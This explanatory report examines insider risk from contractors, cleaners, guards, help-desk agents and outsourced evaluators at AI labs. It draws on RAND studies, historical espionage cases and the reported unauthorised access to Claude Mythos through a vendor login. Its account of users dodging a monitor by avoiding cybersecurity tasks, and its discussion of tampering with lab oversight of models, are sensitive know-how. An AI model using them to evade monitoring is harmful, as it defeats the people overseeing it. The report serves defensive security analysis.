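# Contractors, Cleaners and Support Staff as a Security Risk at AI Labs

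## Which workers around an AI lab are checked least, and what can they reach?

AI labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable AI models. Researchers and engineers do the training, but other people also have a badge or a login. Support workers keep a lab running without doing its research. They clean the offices, guard the doors, repair the cooling, cook lunch, replace failed machines in the data centre and reset forgotten passwords. Many are contractors, who are self-employed or employed by another firm that the lab hires. Some contractors never enter the building. For example, outsourced evaluators rate or test a model's answers from home or from a vendor's office.

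Contractors, cleaners and support staff are all insiders, because an insider is anyone with authorised access to an organisation's premises, systems, people or information, whoever employs them. Insider risk is the chance that an insider causes harm, whether deliberately, carelessly, under pressure or because someone deceived them.

The UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), the government's technical authority on personnel security, once used "insider" only for people who exploit their legitimate access, or intend to. In May 2023 it widened the term to anyone who has, or previously had, authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them, and introduced "insider threat" for those who intend harm or are likely to cause it. Its research had pointed to harm from honest mistakes as well as from malice, and most of the definitions it found in the literature were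 based on access. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses a similar definition, and its page *Insider Threat Mitigation* lists a contractor, a vendor, a custodian and a repair person as examples of insiders who hold a badge. CISA has since revised its full guide, adding material on visitor screening, access control and remote work, according to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026).

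Some specialists still define an insider as a person who betrays trust. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper on personnel security and AI, uses this older definition and points out that NPSA's new wording makes everyone an insider. That point has some force, since a category that includes the whole payroll doesn't help a security team decide where to look. But the broad definition fits support workers better, because a help-desk agent who resets a password for a convincing impostor has betrayed nobody, yet the lab has still lost control of an account.

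### Three routes to harm

A support worker may act on their own initiative, out of greed, conviction or grievance. Australia's Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre (CISC) warns that a loyal worker can change quickly once they feel aggrieved, and that opportunity and circumstance may be enough to turn someone with no previous criminal inclination.

Someone outside the lab may also recruit or coerce the worker. Martin and Mercer think the insiders with the greatest potential to do harm are those recruited and directed by a capable outside group. NPSA's *Insider Risk Guidance* adds that recruitment becomes more attractive as an organisation's physical and cyber defences improve. Recruitment seems especially relevant to support workers, because a recruiter can tell them what is worth taking, which they usually don't know.

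The remaining route is to deceive or impersonate a worker. An attacker might trick a help-desk agent over the phone, or turn up in the cleaning firm's uniform. The real worker may have made an honest mistake, or may not have been involved at all.

These cases are worth separating because a remedy for one can be useless against another. Vetting (checks on a person's identity, history and circumstances before they get access) might turn away a known thief. It is less useful for predicting how someone will respond to a threat against their family two years later, and it does nothing to stop a stranger in a borrowed uniform, whom nobody vetted.

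### What a lab has to protect

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, explains that a thief who copies them avoids the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run the model, the thief still needs its architecture, which the weights may themselves reveal, and computing power, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of text, on average about three quarters of a word). These figures are old now, but they show that using a stolen model costs far less than making one.

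Size gives frontier models some protection against theft. They take up terabytes, and although a drive that holds this much fits in a pocket, copying the file off the servers takes time and leaves traces. RAND therefore regards unauthorised copying of weights as comparatively easy to monitor or prevent. An office cleaner normally has no way to reach the file, but a data centre technician is much closer to it.

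*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to the weights study, describes how stealing algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how that make AI systems better, differs from stealing model weights. A complete training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, but a tuning trick can fit into a few sentences, and so can some of the most valuable ideas in the field. Experts at RAND's workshop gave the example of the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind modern language models. An idea that compact could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. The same insight may exist at once in code, in a planning document, on a whiteboard and in several people's heads, so a lab cannot lock it in one place.

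Stolen weights can be used immediately, but a stolen insight is useful only to someone with the computers, data and engineers to apply it. The likely buyer of a photograph of a whiteboard is therefore a rival developer or a state, which could use the insight in one model after another. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" reports that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

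The same source cites a 2016 experiment across 46 companies in eight countries, in which friendly hackers captured sensitive information just by looking in 91 per cent of attempts. About half of the attempts took under 15 minutes. The success rate is high, but "sensitive information" is a loose category, and the hackers knew what they were looking for. Most people who clean a research office could not tell a breakthrough from a failed idea, but a worker acting for somebody else could pass on what they saw without knowing the difference.

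Credentials, such as passwords, badges and digital keys, matter mainly because they give access to rooms and systems. Offices are careless with them. RAND cites a figure from the 2024 study that 57 per cent of employees write passwords on sticky notes, where anyone who cleans the desks can see them.

The last asset is the lab's oversight of its own models, meaning the people and machines that monitor a model or can halt it. These include the staff who respond to alerts, the servers that run monitoring software and, to some extent, the evaluators, whose ratings help to test and shape a model's behaviour. Martin and Mercer write that the people who fine-tune models for technology companies tend to be poorly paid gig workers whose ethical values are largely unknown. The harm to oversight would be interference rather than theft. RAND's two studies focus on theft and leakage and mostly leave out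 tampering, so a high score on RAND's scale is only indirect evidence that nobody can disable a lab's monitoring.

### RAND's five attackers and five security levels

RAND sorts attacks into five "operational capacities", according to what the attacker can spend on a single operation.

| Capacity | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One, with some security expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
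| 2 | Professional opportunist | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicate, or an insider | Ten experienced professionals; an insider has fewer resources but real access | Several months | $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state-backed group on a standard operation | 100, from varied professions | A year | $10 million |
| 5 | Most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion |

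RAND's five security levels correspond to the five attacker capacities. A lab at level 1 can probably stop amateurs, a lab at level 2 can probably stop most opportunists, and so on. RAND is more cautious about level 5, which it describes as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations.

RAND places insiders in the third capacity, so the threat model for a level 2 lab leaves them out, even though RAND counts them among the biggest risks such a lab faces. A level 2 lab does guard its data centres, and it restricts and logs visitors. Defences aimed at insiders start at level 3, where RAND also wants the lab to monitor and secure its entire supply chain, including the air conditioners.

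RAND groups insiders with crime syndicates in its third capacity because robust defence against either takes a similar investment, though the measures only partly overlap. Its typical insider is something like a senior member of the research team, who has little money but a great deal of access. A caterer has little of either, and acting alone is probably less of a danger to the weights than the third capacity implies. But if a foreign intelligence service recruits the caterer, the caterer's own skills matter little, and the operation belongs to the fourth or fifth capacity, which a lab at level 3 has not prepared for.

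### Who reaches what

The next table shows a common pattern in large offices and data centres. Practice varies by country and firm, and individual labs will differ from this pattern. The last row is for comparison.

| Role | Employer | Usual hours | Rooms or systems reached | Typical checks | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner | Cleaning firm, sometimes its subcontractor | Evenings and nights | Offices, meeting rooms, whiteboards, waste paper | Identity and right to work; sometimes criminal record | Cleaning firm's site lead |
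| Guard | Security firm | Shifts, day and night | Most doors, camera feeds, visitor logs | Identity, criminal record, often a licence | Security firm, with the lab's security manager |
| Electrician or cooling engineer | Building contractor or equipment maker | Daytime visits and emergency call-outs | Plant rooms, power and cooling for servers | Trade qualifications, employer's own checks | Building manager |
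| Caterer | Catering firm | Daytime and events | Canteen, meeting rooms, overheard talk | Identity and right to work | Catering manager |
| Data-centre technician | Data-centre operator or its contractor | Shifts, day and night | Server halls, machines, replaced drives | Identity, criminal record, work history | Data-centre operator |
| Help-desk agent | Outsourcing firm or the lab | Shifts, often remote | Password resets, account settings | Identity and work history | Outsourcing firm's team leader |
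| Outsourced evaluator | Data-work vendor or online platform | Flexible, remote | Test interfaces, rating instructions, sometimes unreleased models | Identity and a skills test | Vendor's project manager |
| Staff researcher | The lab | Daytime, often late | Code, documents, experiments, sometimes weights | Interviews, references, background check | Research manager |

This pattern suggests that cleaners and caterers face the lightest checks of anyone who enters the building, and evaluators the lightest of anyone who logs in. Cleaners and caterers can mostly reach insights they see or overhear, along with credentials left exposed. Guards and data-centre technicians can reach more, but their employers usually vet them more carefully. Help-desk agents are the exception, because they go through fairly ordinary checks yet can change other people's credentials, possibly including those of senior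 researchers.

### Why scrutiny thins out

These groups are large. In March 2019 Google had about 121,000 temps and contractors and 102,000 full-time employees, according to an internal document described in a New York Times story that the NZ Herald republished. Contract workers thus made up about 54 per cent of the workforce. The same story gives an estimate of 40 to 50 per cent for most technology firms, from OnContracting, a site that helps people find such jobs. The Google count is more than seven years old. Its parent company, Alphabet, had 198,933 direct employees at the end of June 2026, according to dev.ua's *The AI boom did not prevent Google from increasing its staff*, but the present share of contractors can't be calculated without an equally recent count of them.

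Google says that employees of outside vendors make up the overwhelming majority of this workforce, temps about 3 per cent and independent contractors less than half a per cent. The vendors' fields include cafes, transport, customer support and physical security, which nearly match the jobs in the table. All these numbers are for a giant company, not a specialist lab. A smaller lab that rents its offices and computing may well depend even more on other firms' staff.

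Subcontracting distances workers from the organisation they could harm, partly by design. American law usually decides whether a company is a worker's employer by how much control it has over things like hiring and schedules. Directly supervising a vendor's staff therefore strengthens the case that a company owes them an employer's obligations. *Temps in Tech* (2021), by the National Employment Law Project, an American workers' rights organisation, describes units made up entirely of contract workers under an agency's supervisor, which may reduce this legal risk. The law thus gives a lab a financial reason to avoid supervising these workers, even though good security requires someone at the lab to know them and notice when something is wrong.

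In the New York Times story, three workers said that many contractors who had reported to a Google employee now reported to another contractor, the only one allowed to speak to full-time staff. Contractors also said that some emails about workplace security went to employees but not to them, although they shared the same offices. After a shooting at YouTube's offices, two contractors there said they had received no security updates, while the company maintained that its updates had reached everybody. TechEquity Collaborative's *Contract Working Conditions in Tech*, which draws on interviews with contract workers, also found disjointed management and a "firewall" between them and direct employees. A contractor cut off from employees in this way may not know whom to tell about a strange request. Google gives its extended workforce the same helpline as its employees, with an anonymous option,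 which should help if people know about it and trust it.

Google excludes its contract workers from certain internal systems. Whatever the motive, this separation has the real benefit of limiting what those workers can leak. It does much less to protect information left on a whiteboard.

With each extra firm in a chain of vendors, the lab relies more heavily on somebody else's word that workers were checked. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside Google’s shadow workforce of contract laborers* (2018) found that Google's contract workers came through several outside agencies, and the company declined to say how many. For AI data work, the Dutch research group SOMO counted at least 30 intermediary companies serving Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia between them.

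Turnover weakens informal scrutiny, where colleagues know one another and notice a change. Some turnover is built into the contracts. Google limited contractors to two years on a project, after which some took a six-month break and came back to a similar role, and SOMO reports that the big technology companies shift data work from vendor to vendor. Where staff change every few months, a new face attracts little attention, which makes it easier for an impostor to get in. Turnover also means that more workers have to be vetted, under more time pressure, even though they may soon leave.

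A cleaner who comes in after the researchers leave, so as not to disturb them, spends long stretches alone among their desks. The person best placed to notice anything odd at that hour is usually a guard, who works for a different contractor and may not know which rooms the cleaner is supposed to be in.

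## What happened when spies and thieves used cleaners, guards and maintenance workers?

In the autumn of 2004 a gang tried to steal £229 million from the London office of Sumitomo Mitsui, a Japanese bank. Two hackers sat down at the bank's computers over a weekend, logged in with stolen passwords and ordered transfers to accounts abroad, but none of the transfers went through.

According to reports of the trial, the bank's own security supervisor let the hackers in, and nobody dressed as a cleaner. Security specialists still use the case as a warning about cleaners. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that the attackers posed as janitors to install keyloggers, which record what someone types.

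### How janitors got into the Sumitomo story

The claim about the janitors comes from early press reports. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues took it from RAND's 2024 study of model weights, which cites an April 2005 article in The Register, a technology news site. Police were still investigating then, and the trial was almost four years away. Around the same time, Accountancy Age's *Bank attack used key-loggers costing just £20* cited unnamed sources who said that cleaning staff, or people posing as cleaners, had attached small recording devices to the machines.

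An official denial quickly followed. iTnews' *How to clean up after Sumitomo Mitsui*, a column by the editor of a security magazine, mentions the denial and then discusses, for argument's sake, how useful a cleaner's disguise would be. Few people seem to have noticed the denial. In December 2006, *Insider Identity Theft*, by the security writer Schneier (2006), quoted a news article that still blamed "thieves disguised as cleaning staff".

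The trial opened at Snaresbrook Crown Court in January 2009. The jury heard that a security supervisor had smuggled in two hackers by pretending they were friends who had come for a game of cards, according to Brown's report for The Times, *Hackers tried to steal hundreds of millions from bank, court told* (2009). Ando's BBC report, *The big heist that came so close*, describes how the two men went to reception one evening in September and asked for the supervisor, Kevin O'Donoghue. The receptionist was not suspicious, and O'Donoghue took them upstairs.

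The early reports were also wrong about the equipment. The Register's *How police busted UK's biggest cybercrime case* (2009), based on an interview with the detective who led the investigation, says that the hackers used commercial software, not the specialist hardware described in the first reports. Computing, the magazine that had supplied Accountancy Age with the story about cleaners, published a long account after the trial that centred on the guard. It survives as iTnews' *Foiling a thoroughly modern bank heist*.

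The trial version is much better supported. O'Donoghue pleaded guilty, and cameras had filmed him with the two men. The janitor version rests on anonymous sources, who may have guessed that cleaners were involved because someone had tampered with desk computers out of hours, when people expect to find cleaners there. The mistake matters in practice because a lab that learned the wrong version might tighten its checks on cleaners and ask the guards to enforce them.

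### What the Sumitomo guard did

O'Donoghue had no known criminal history. According to iTnews, people had heard him bragging in pubs about his role at the bank, and the gang recruited him specifically for this job. He told police that somebody had coerced him and threatened his family. Ando reports that camera footage showed him laughing and joking as he led the hackers to a terminal. The footage doesn't rule out a threat, but he later admitted conspiracy to steal.

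Exactly who recruited O'Donoghue remains unclear. Detectives looked for a link between him and Hugh Rodley, whom the judge called the chief executive of the theft, but found none. They traced Rodley through the bank accounts instead.

On their September visit the hackers installed software that recorded passwords, and a few weeks later they returned and used those passwords to attempt the transfers from the accounts of large corporate customers such as Toshiba. Reports differ on why the transfers failed. The Register says that the hackers made errors in a field of the interbank transfer form, while The Independent's *Bogus peer 'defrauded 1,000 people'* says that they mistyped a password. The bank credited its own systems and controls. In each version, the payment system stopped the theft after every protection that depended on the guard had failed.

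Staff came in on Monday to find cut cables and computers that didn't work. The police found that most of the security cameras had recorded nothing, because O'Donoghue had tampered with them. He had overlooked two or three, which showed him entering the building with two strangers.

A few colleagues had challenged him earlier about his visitors, and he told them the story about the card game. Others had wondered why he had begun asking about extra access badges. Either observation might have exposed the plot weeks before the theft if someone outside the security team had followed it up.

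The Register reports that O'Donoghue went to prison for four years and four months, one hacker for four years, the other for three and a half, and Rodley for eight. David Nash, who fronted many of the bank accounts, got three years. The jury cleared one defendant, and another died just before the trial.

The basic weakness at Sumitomo was that the security supervisor could both admit visitors and interfere with the cameras that would have recorded them. Requiring a second person to approve weekend visitors would have been a better safeguard than more patrols, as would an alert to somebody outside the guard team when cameras stopped recording. RAND recommends frequent sweeps for intruders, perhaps hourly, from security level 3 upwards, but these wouldn't have helped much at Sumitomo because the supervisor himself had let the intruders in.

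The bank later linked its physical and electronic access systems and made staff log on with one-time passwords and fingerprint checks. One-time passwords would have made the recorded passwords useless. Linking the two systems lets a bank detect when an employee appears to have logged on at a desk on a Saturday without entering the building.

### Guards in Dallas and Berlin who acted for themselves

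Jesse McGraw worked for United Protection Services as the night guard at a medical building in Dallas. He also led a small hacking group called the Electronik Tribulation Army. Nobody recruited him, but during his shifts in early 2009 he got into more than 14 of the building's computers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Arlington Security Guard, Who Hacked Into Hospital's Computer System, Pleads Guilty* (2010). He removed security software from some of them and installed programs that let him control them remotely. He planned to use the machines to flood rival hackers' websites with traffic.

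McGraw doesn't seem to have been interested in the hospital, but two of the computers could have affected patients. One, at a nurses' station, gave staff access to medical records. The other, in a locked room, controlled heating and cooling for two floors used by a surgery centre. Prosecutors pointed out that a change in temperature could have harmed vulnerable patients and spoiled drugs.

In 2010 prosecutors said that McGraw could have altered patient records only by getting past additional security measures. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Security Guard, Who Hacked Into Hospital's Computer System, Is Sentenced* (2011) omits that qualification. According to both statements, the government had no evidence that he had looked at or changed any patient's record.

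McGraw filmed one of his intrusions, set it to the theme from "Mission Impossible" and posted it on YouTube. His videos brought him to the FBI's attention, according to Campus Safety's *Hospital computer hacker sentenced to 9 years in prison*. He was arrested in June, about four months after the earliest intrusion that prosecutors dated, on 12 February. He pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to 110 months in prison and ordered him to pay $31,881 in restitution.

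The locked door didn't help because McGraw, as a guard, was trusted to look after locked doors. Taking away his badge when he left wouldn't have been enough either, because his remote access would still have worked. He had recently given a week's notice, and *Carrell Clinic guard indicted* (2009) notes that his last day was to be 3 July, the day before the planned attack. Two ordinary measures would probably have caught him much sooner: an alert when security software disappears from a computer, and a log of who enters plant rooms at night, read by somebody other than the guard. An AI data centre has the same exposure because its servers depend on cooling equipment in rooms that guards and maintenance staff can open.

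David Smith, a former Royal Air Force serviceman, guarded the British embassy in Berlin. He had worked there for five years by most accounts, though the Crown Prosecution Service's *Embassy employee convicted of spying for the Russian State* gives eight. Smith admitted passing information to Russia's military attaché in the city, according to the German broadcaster DW. Prosecutors said he was motivated by greed and a hatred of his own country.

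The authorities caught Smith in a sting operation in August 2021. *British embassy staffer who spied for Russia gets 13 years in jail* (Dunton, 2023) reports that hidden cameras recorded him reviewing and filming the embassy's camera system, and that German police then arrested him. Such footage can be valuable to a foreign intelligence service because it shows who comes and goes and what the cameras cover.

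Smith pleaded guilty to eight offences under the Official Secrets Act, but he gave a version of events that the prosecution rejected. Mr Justice Wall held a separate hearing, at which Smith gave evidence, because that version would have made a significant difference to the sentence. He then sentenced Smith to 13 years and two months (sentencing remarks, *R v David Smith*, 2023).

He also said that Smith had developed anti-British and anti-Western feelings while working at the embassy, and that co-workers had the impression that he sympathised with Russia. A pre-employment check could not have found feelings that he developed later. His colleagues were in a better position to notice them, as they had been at Sumitomo. Most people who hold unpopular political views betray nobody, so it would be wrong to treat such views as evidence of spying. But if a guard's hostility to his employer is obvious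 to the people around him, a manager could reasonably talk to him about it, and perhaps look more closely at what he does with the camera system.

A site that relies on one guard is vulnerable even if the guard is honest. RAND mentions robbers who broke into a Chicago data centre, incapacitated the guard and stole server equipment. It was the fourth break-in there in two years.

### A cleaner who offered and two who refused

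Omri Goren and his partner cleaned the home of Benny Gantz, then Israel's defence minister. In autumn 2021 Goren wrote to Black Shadow, a hacker group linked to Iran, and offered to spy on Gantz for money. Israel Hayom's *Worker at defense minister's home arrested for allegedly spying for Iran* (2021) says that Goren approached the group of his own accord, proposed to put spyware on Gantz's computer and photographed Gantz's desk.

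The authorities arrested Goren within days and said they had learned of his offer before he could damage national security. The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, also said that he had no access to security-related material in the house, according to JNS's *Israeli defense minister's cleaner convicted of trying to pass info*. The agency had reason to play the incident down, and a minister's desk and personal computer would interest a foreign intelligence service even without any secret papers. Still, there is no sign that the hackers got anything important.

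Prosecutors dropped the espionage charges in a plea deal. Goren confessed to the lesser offence of attempting to pass information to an enemy and received three years in prison, as SecurityWeek's *Israeli Defence Minister's Cleaner Sentenced for Spying Attempt* also reports.

Vetting was the obvious failure, because Goren had already served four prison sentences, as Zitun and Ben Kimon report in *Cleaner at Gantz's home attempted to contact Iran-linked hackers, officials say*. The Shin Bet sanctioned two of its staff after an internal review, according to Ynetnews. But Goren had also worked in the house for three years and could still photograph the desk. A locked study would have limited what he had to sell, whatever his past. Restricting access matters more for a private company than for a defence minister, since few companies would find out within days that a cleaner had written to a hacker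 group.

Two cleaners in Washington behaved very differently in June 2000. They worked for the contractor P&R Enterprises, and the offices they cleaned included that of the Association for Competitive Technology, a trade group that got much of its money from Microsoft. The group had sided with Microsoft in the US government's antitrust case, which was then near its climax. *Police Probe Attempt to Buy Garbage Linked to Microsoft* (Bridis, 2000), a Wall Street Journal report, describes what happened next.

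On the evening of 1 June a woman offered the cleaners $50 to $60 each to take the group's rubbish to another office on the same floor. They declined. Five days later she came back and offered $500 each, with another $200 for their supervisor, and they declined again. She then left a business card for their general manager and said that she was investigating a criminal case, but he never called her.

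CNNfn's *Woman offered to buy trash from office of Microsoft-linked trade group* (2000) reports that the trade group's president confirmed the offers. Later that month, Microsoft's software rival Oracle admitted hiring a detective agency, Investigative Group International, to look into Microsoft's allies. CBS News' *Oracle Hired Firm To Eye Microsoft Allies* reports that the agency's work allegedly included the offer to the cleaners. Oracle defended its investigation of two other groups but didn't take specific responsibility for this one.

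Nobody had faced charges when the story broke, and the police thought that trying to buy the rubbish probably wasn't illegal. The plan was still fairly elaborate. A company called Upstream Technologies had leased the office down the hall for three months from May. The Wall Street Journal found no evidence that it existed as a corporation, and the company's phone records showed five outgoing calls in a month, none longer than 48 seconds. FreedomWorks' *Oracle Hired a Detective Agency To Investigate Microsoft's Allies*, a reposted news story, adds that the woman had got in with another tenant's key. The building's managers had therefore made the entry possible by renting space to a tenant they hadn't properly checked.

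The story about a criminal case fits a warning in RAND's report that recruiters don't have to reveal who they are or what they want. They can invent a purpose the worker might approve of. A cleaner who thinks they are helping to expose a crime may not feel they are betraying anyone.

The trade group didn't shred its rubbish, so it depended on the cleaners' honesty. RAND expects a lab to shred printed work material from security level 2, and shredding would have left the woman with very little to buy. The cleaning firm rewarded the crew with a pizza party and cheques for far less than the $500 each that they had turned down. The reward still showed the rest of the staff that the firm wanted to hear about such offers.

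### Fake renovators and a planted mechanic

Intelligence services have used maintenance work as cover, though far less is known about these operations than about the criminal cases. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a 2004 operation in which Australian agents posed as aid workers renovating government offices in Dili, the capital of East Timor, and planted listening devices in the cabinet room. The two countries were negotiating over oil and gas, and the recordings gave Australia an advantage in talks worth billions of dollars. The account comes from a 2015 report by an Australian broadcaster.

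Dili is the only case here in which outsiders disguised themselves as support workers. Renovation is good cover because builders are expected to open walls and bring in equipment, and they may have a room to themselves for days. Identity checks might have missed agents with well-prepared false identities. A search of the room after the work, before ministers used it again, would have had a better chance of exposing the operation, as would an escort who understood the job well enough to question an unnecessary hole.

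The other operation is Stuxnet, the malicious software that sabotaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. The plant's control systems were cut off from the internet, so somebody had to carry the software inside. RAND cites a 2019 Yahoo News investigation, which reported that a mechanic working with Dutch intelligence as a mole did this with a USB device, either by connecting it directly to the control systems or by infecting an engineer's equipment. The attackers reportedly set up several front companies to get him into the plant, and they also attacked five of the plant's suppliers.

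RAND calls the mechanic's role alleged, and rightly so, because the story rests on intelligence sources. If it is true, this case should worry an AI lab most. The mechanic reportedly first gathered details of the plant's systems, which helped the developers target the software, and later brought the software inside. Delivering it took little skill because others had built it. If Iran had looked into his employer, it could have found a real company with real paperwork. A ban on connecting outside devices to the control systems would have been a more direct defence, provided that somebody stood next to him and enforced it.

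### Comparing the seven cases

| Case | Worker | Route | What exposed it | Control that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumitomo, London, 2004 | Security supervisor | Recruited, perhaps under threat | Cut cables, then footage that the guard had missed | One man handled both visitors and cameras |
| Medical building, Dallas, 2009 | Contract night guard | Own initiative | His own videos | Nobody checked what the guard did in locked rooms |
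| British embassy, Berlin, 2021 | Guard | Own initiative | Sting operation | Little follow-up on a guard's visible hostility |
| Minister's home, Israel, 2021 | Cleaner | Own initiative | Authorities learned of his offer | Vetting, and an open desk |
| Trade group, Washington, 2000 | Two contract cleaners | Attempted recruitment | The cleaners refused and told their firm | Tenant checks and shredding |
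| Cabinet offices, Dili, 2004 | None; agents posed as renovators | Impersonation | Press report years later | No effective search after the work |
| Natanz, Iran | Mechanic | Recruited and placed through front companies (alleged) | Press report years later | Supplier checks and control of devices |

Three of the seven cases involved guards, two involved cleaners, one involved a mechanic and one involved outsiders in disguise. Under the janitor version of the Sumitomo case, guards and outsiders in disguise would each account for two cases.

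It is a little surprising that guards feature so prominently, since they face stricter checks, but they also have wider access. All three abused something they had been hired to protect or operate. O'Donoghue interfered with cameras, Smith filmed a camera system and McGraw used his access to locked rooms. The cleaners had more limited opportunities. Goren got only as far as a desk, and the Washington crew could have handed over some bags of paper.

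Three workers acted on their own initiative. Outside groups recruited the Sumitomo supervisor and, if the reports are right, the Natanz mechanic. The only documented refusal was in Washington, where both cleaners turned the money down twice and their firm's manager heard about it.

These counts should not be treated as probabilities, because famous cases are a selected sample. A cleaner who turns down a stranger's offer rarely makes the news. The Washington pair did because Microsoft was involved and the offer came just before a landmark ruling. Careless offenders are also easier to catch, and these cases include one who filmed himself and another who forgot some of the cameras. The two operations by intelligence services succeeded and stayed out of the press for years. Any similar operations that remain undiscovered are missing from the list, so the cases probably understate what a capable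 state can do with a maintenance crew.

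## What has gone wrong with outsourced staff who hold logins?

In all seven of those cases somebody had to get inside a building, where a camera or a colleague might see them. A login can work from anywhere, and an outsourced evaluator or support agent may sit thousands of kilometres from the lab. A single login may open thousands of customer records or an unreleased model.

A help-desk agent who resets an employee's password may also replace the second factor, the extra code or device that proves who is logging in. An impostor who gets both can log in as that employee, and the logs will show the employee's name. A cleaner with a master key can get into a researcher's office but can't log in as the researcher.

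### The Claude Mythos Preview case

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company did not release the model to the public but shared it with selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their own software first. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and says around 40 other organisations also got access.

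Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since. The forum's members look for information about unreleased AI models.

One member of a group that reportedly gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos model worked for a contractor that evaluates the company's models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The group reportedly found the model by combining this person's credentials with information from an earlier data breach at another company, the AI recruiting and training start-up Mercor.

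Anthropic has confirmed much less than this. It said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments", which AFP's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to Mythos AI model* (2026) describes as a computer system reserved for outside vendors. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* adds that the company uses a small number of such vendors to help develop its models. Davies (2026) reports in *Hackers breach Anthropic's 'too dangerous to release' Mythos AI model, report* that Anthropic had no evidence that its own systems were affected or that the activity had spread beyond the vendor's environment.

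The rest of the story depends mostly on a source whom Bloomberg did not name because the person feared reprisal. The source supported the account with documents, screenshots and a live demonstration. The demonstration is good evidence that the group could use Mythos in April, but weaker evidence of when the access began or what the group had done with it.

Bloomberg's source may also have been the insider. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that the group relied on the access of the person Bloomberg had interviewed, and VKTR gives the same account. An insider would know the facts first-hand but would also have a strong motive to make the incident sound harmless.

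The users were reportedly curious about the model and avoided cybersecurity tasks. SiliconANGLE reports that they did so to escape detection, and a monitor looking only for attempted cyberattacks would probably have missed them. Bloomberg's source claimed that the group could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models, which the company's published statement doesn't address.

None of these reports describes anyone copying the model weights. This matters because a lab can cut off someone who uses its model through a login, whereas a thief with the weights can run the model indefinitely. The group had access as late as 23 April, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Anthropic said it was investigating "a report", so it is unclear whether the company or its vendor had noticed anything unusual during the first two weeks.

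### Who was at fault over Mythos?

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at the software firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access. He may be right about that, but the access reportedly came through a firm that tests models for Anthropic, and having fewer partners would not have prevented it. Lindner also said that if members of a random forum had got in, China must have done so already. He offered no evidence of a Chinese breach, although a state certainly could afford to recruit the same contractor.

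The Next Web calls the case a vendor security failure as much as a failure in how Anthropic governed its model. The balance depends on whether the contractor's own login was supposed to open Mythos, a detail the public accounts leave out. If it was, the main failure was that a worker shared their access, and the vendor should have noticed strangers using it. If it wasn't, most of the blame falls on whoever set the permissions. Least privilege is the rule that each person gets only the access a task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. Under that rule, a login issued for testing one model would not have opened another, even for someone who knew where to look.

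The trade press had not identified the vendor when Jungco wrote on 22 April, so the vendor's account is missing. Techopedia's *Anthropic’s Locked-Down Mythos Model Hit by Access Claim* reports that the activity appeared to involve an external development platform, not the systems Anthropic uses to serve customers.

Anthropic continued to widen access. On 2 June it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organisations would join, each of which first had to meet its security requirements. Those requirements apply to partners, and it is unclear whether Anthropic also tightened the rules for the vendors that test its models, where the trouble had started. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that a week later the company released Fable 5 to the public, a Mythos-level model with safeguards to stop ordinary users from hacking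 infrastructure. It kept a version with fewer restrictions, Mythos 5, for a small group of defenders.

The forum therefore had a head start of about two months over the public. That is only a curiosity to a hobbyist, but a criminal group could have used the time to look for the same weaknesses that Anthropic's partners were trying to repair.

### Coinbase and the price of a photograph

Money seems to have played no part in the Mythos case, but Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed in May 2025 that criminals had paid support workers outside the United States to copy customers' details. The company told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had received an email on 11 May from someone who claimed to hold the data. Coinbase refused to pay the $20 million the blackmailer wanted and offered the same amount as a reward for information leading to the criminals' arrest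 and conviction.

Coinbase told Maine's attorney general that the breach affected 69,461 people and began on 26 December 2024. The stolen records included names, addresses, images of identity documents, account balances and the last four digits of social security numbers. The support agents had no access to passwords and couldn't move anybody's money.

The criminals wanted customers' details so that they could contact them, pose as Coinbase and talk them into handing over their cryptocurrency. Coinbase promised to reimburse customers who were tricked, and estimated the total cost at $180 million to $400million. It recorded more than $300 million of that in the second quarter of 2025. Permission to view records, without the power to change them, was enough to cause these losses. An outsourced evaluator who can only read a model's answers is in a similar position, since a rival might pay for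 the answers.

Reuters reported in June 2025 that at least part of the breach involved TaskUs, an American outsourcing company. According to its sources, a TaskUs worker in Indore, India, was caught photographing her work computer with her own phone, and the company then dismissed more than 200 people at the site.

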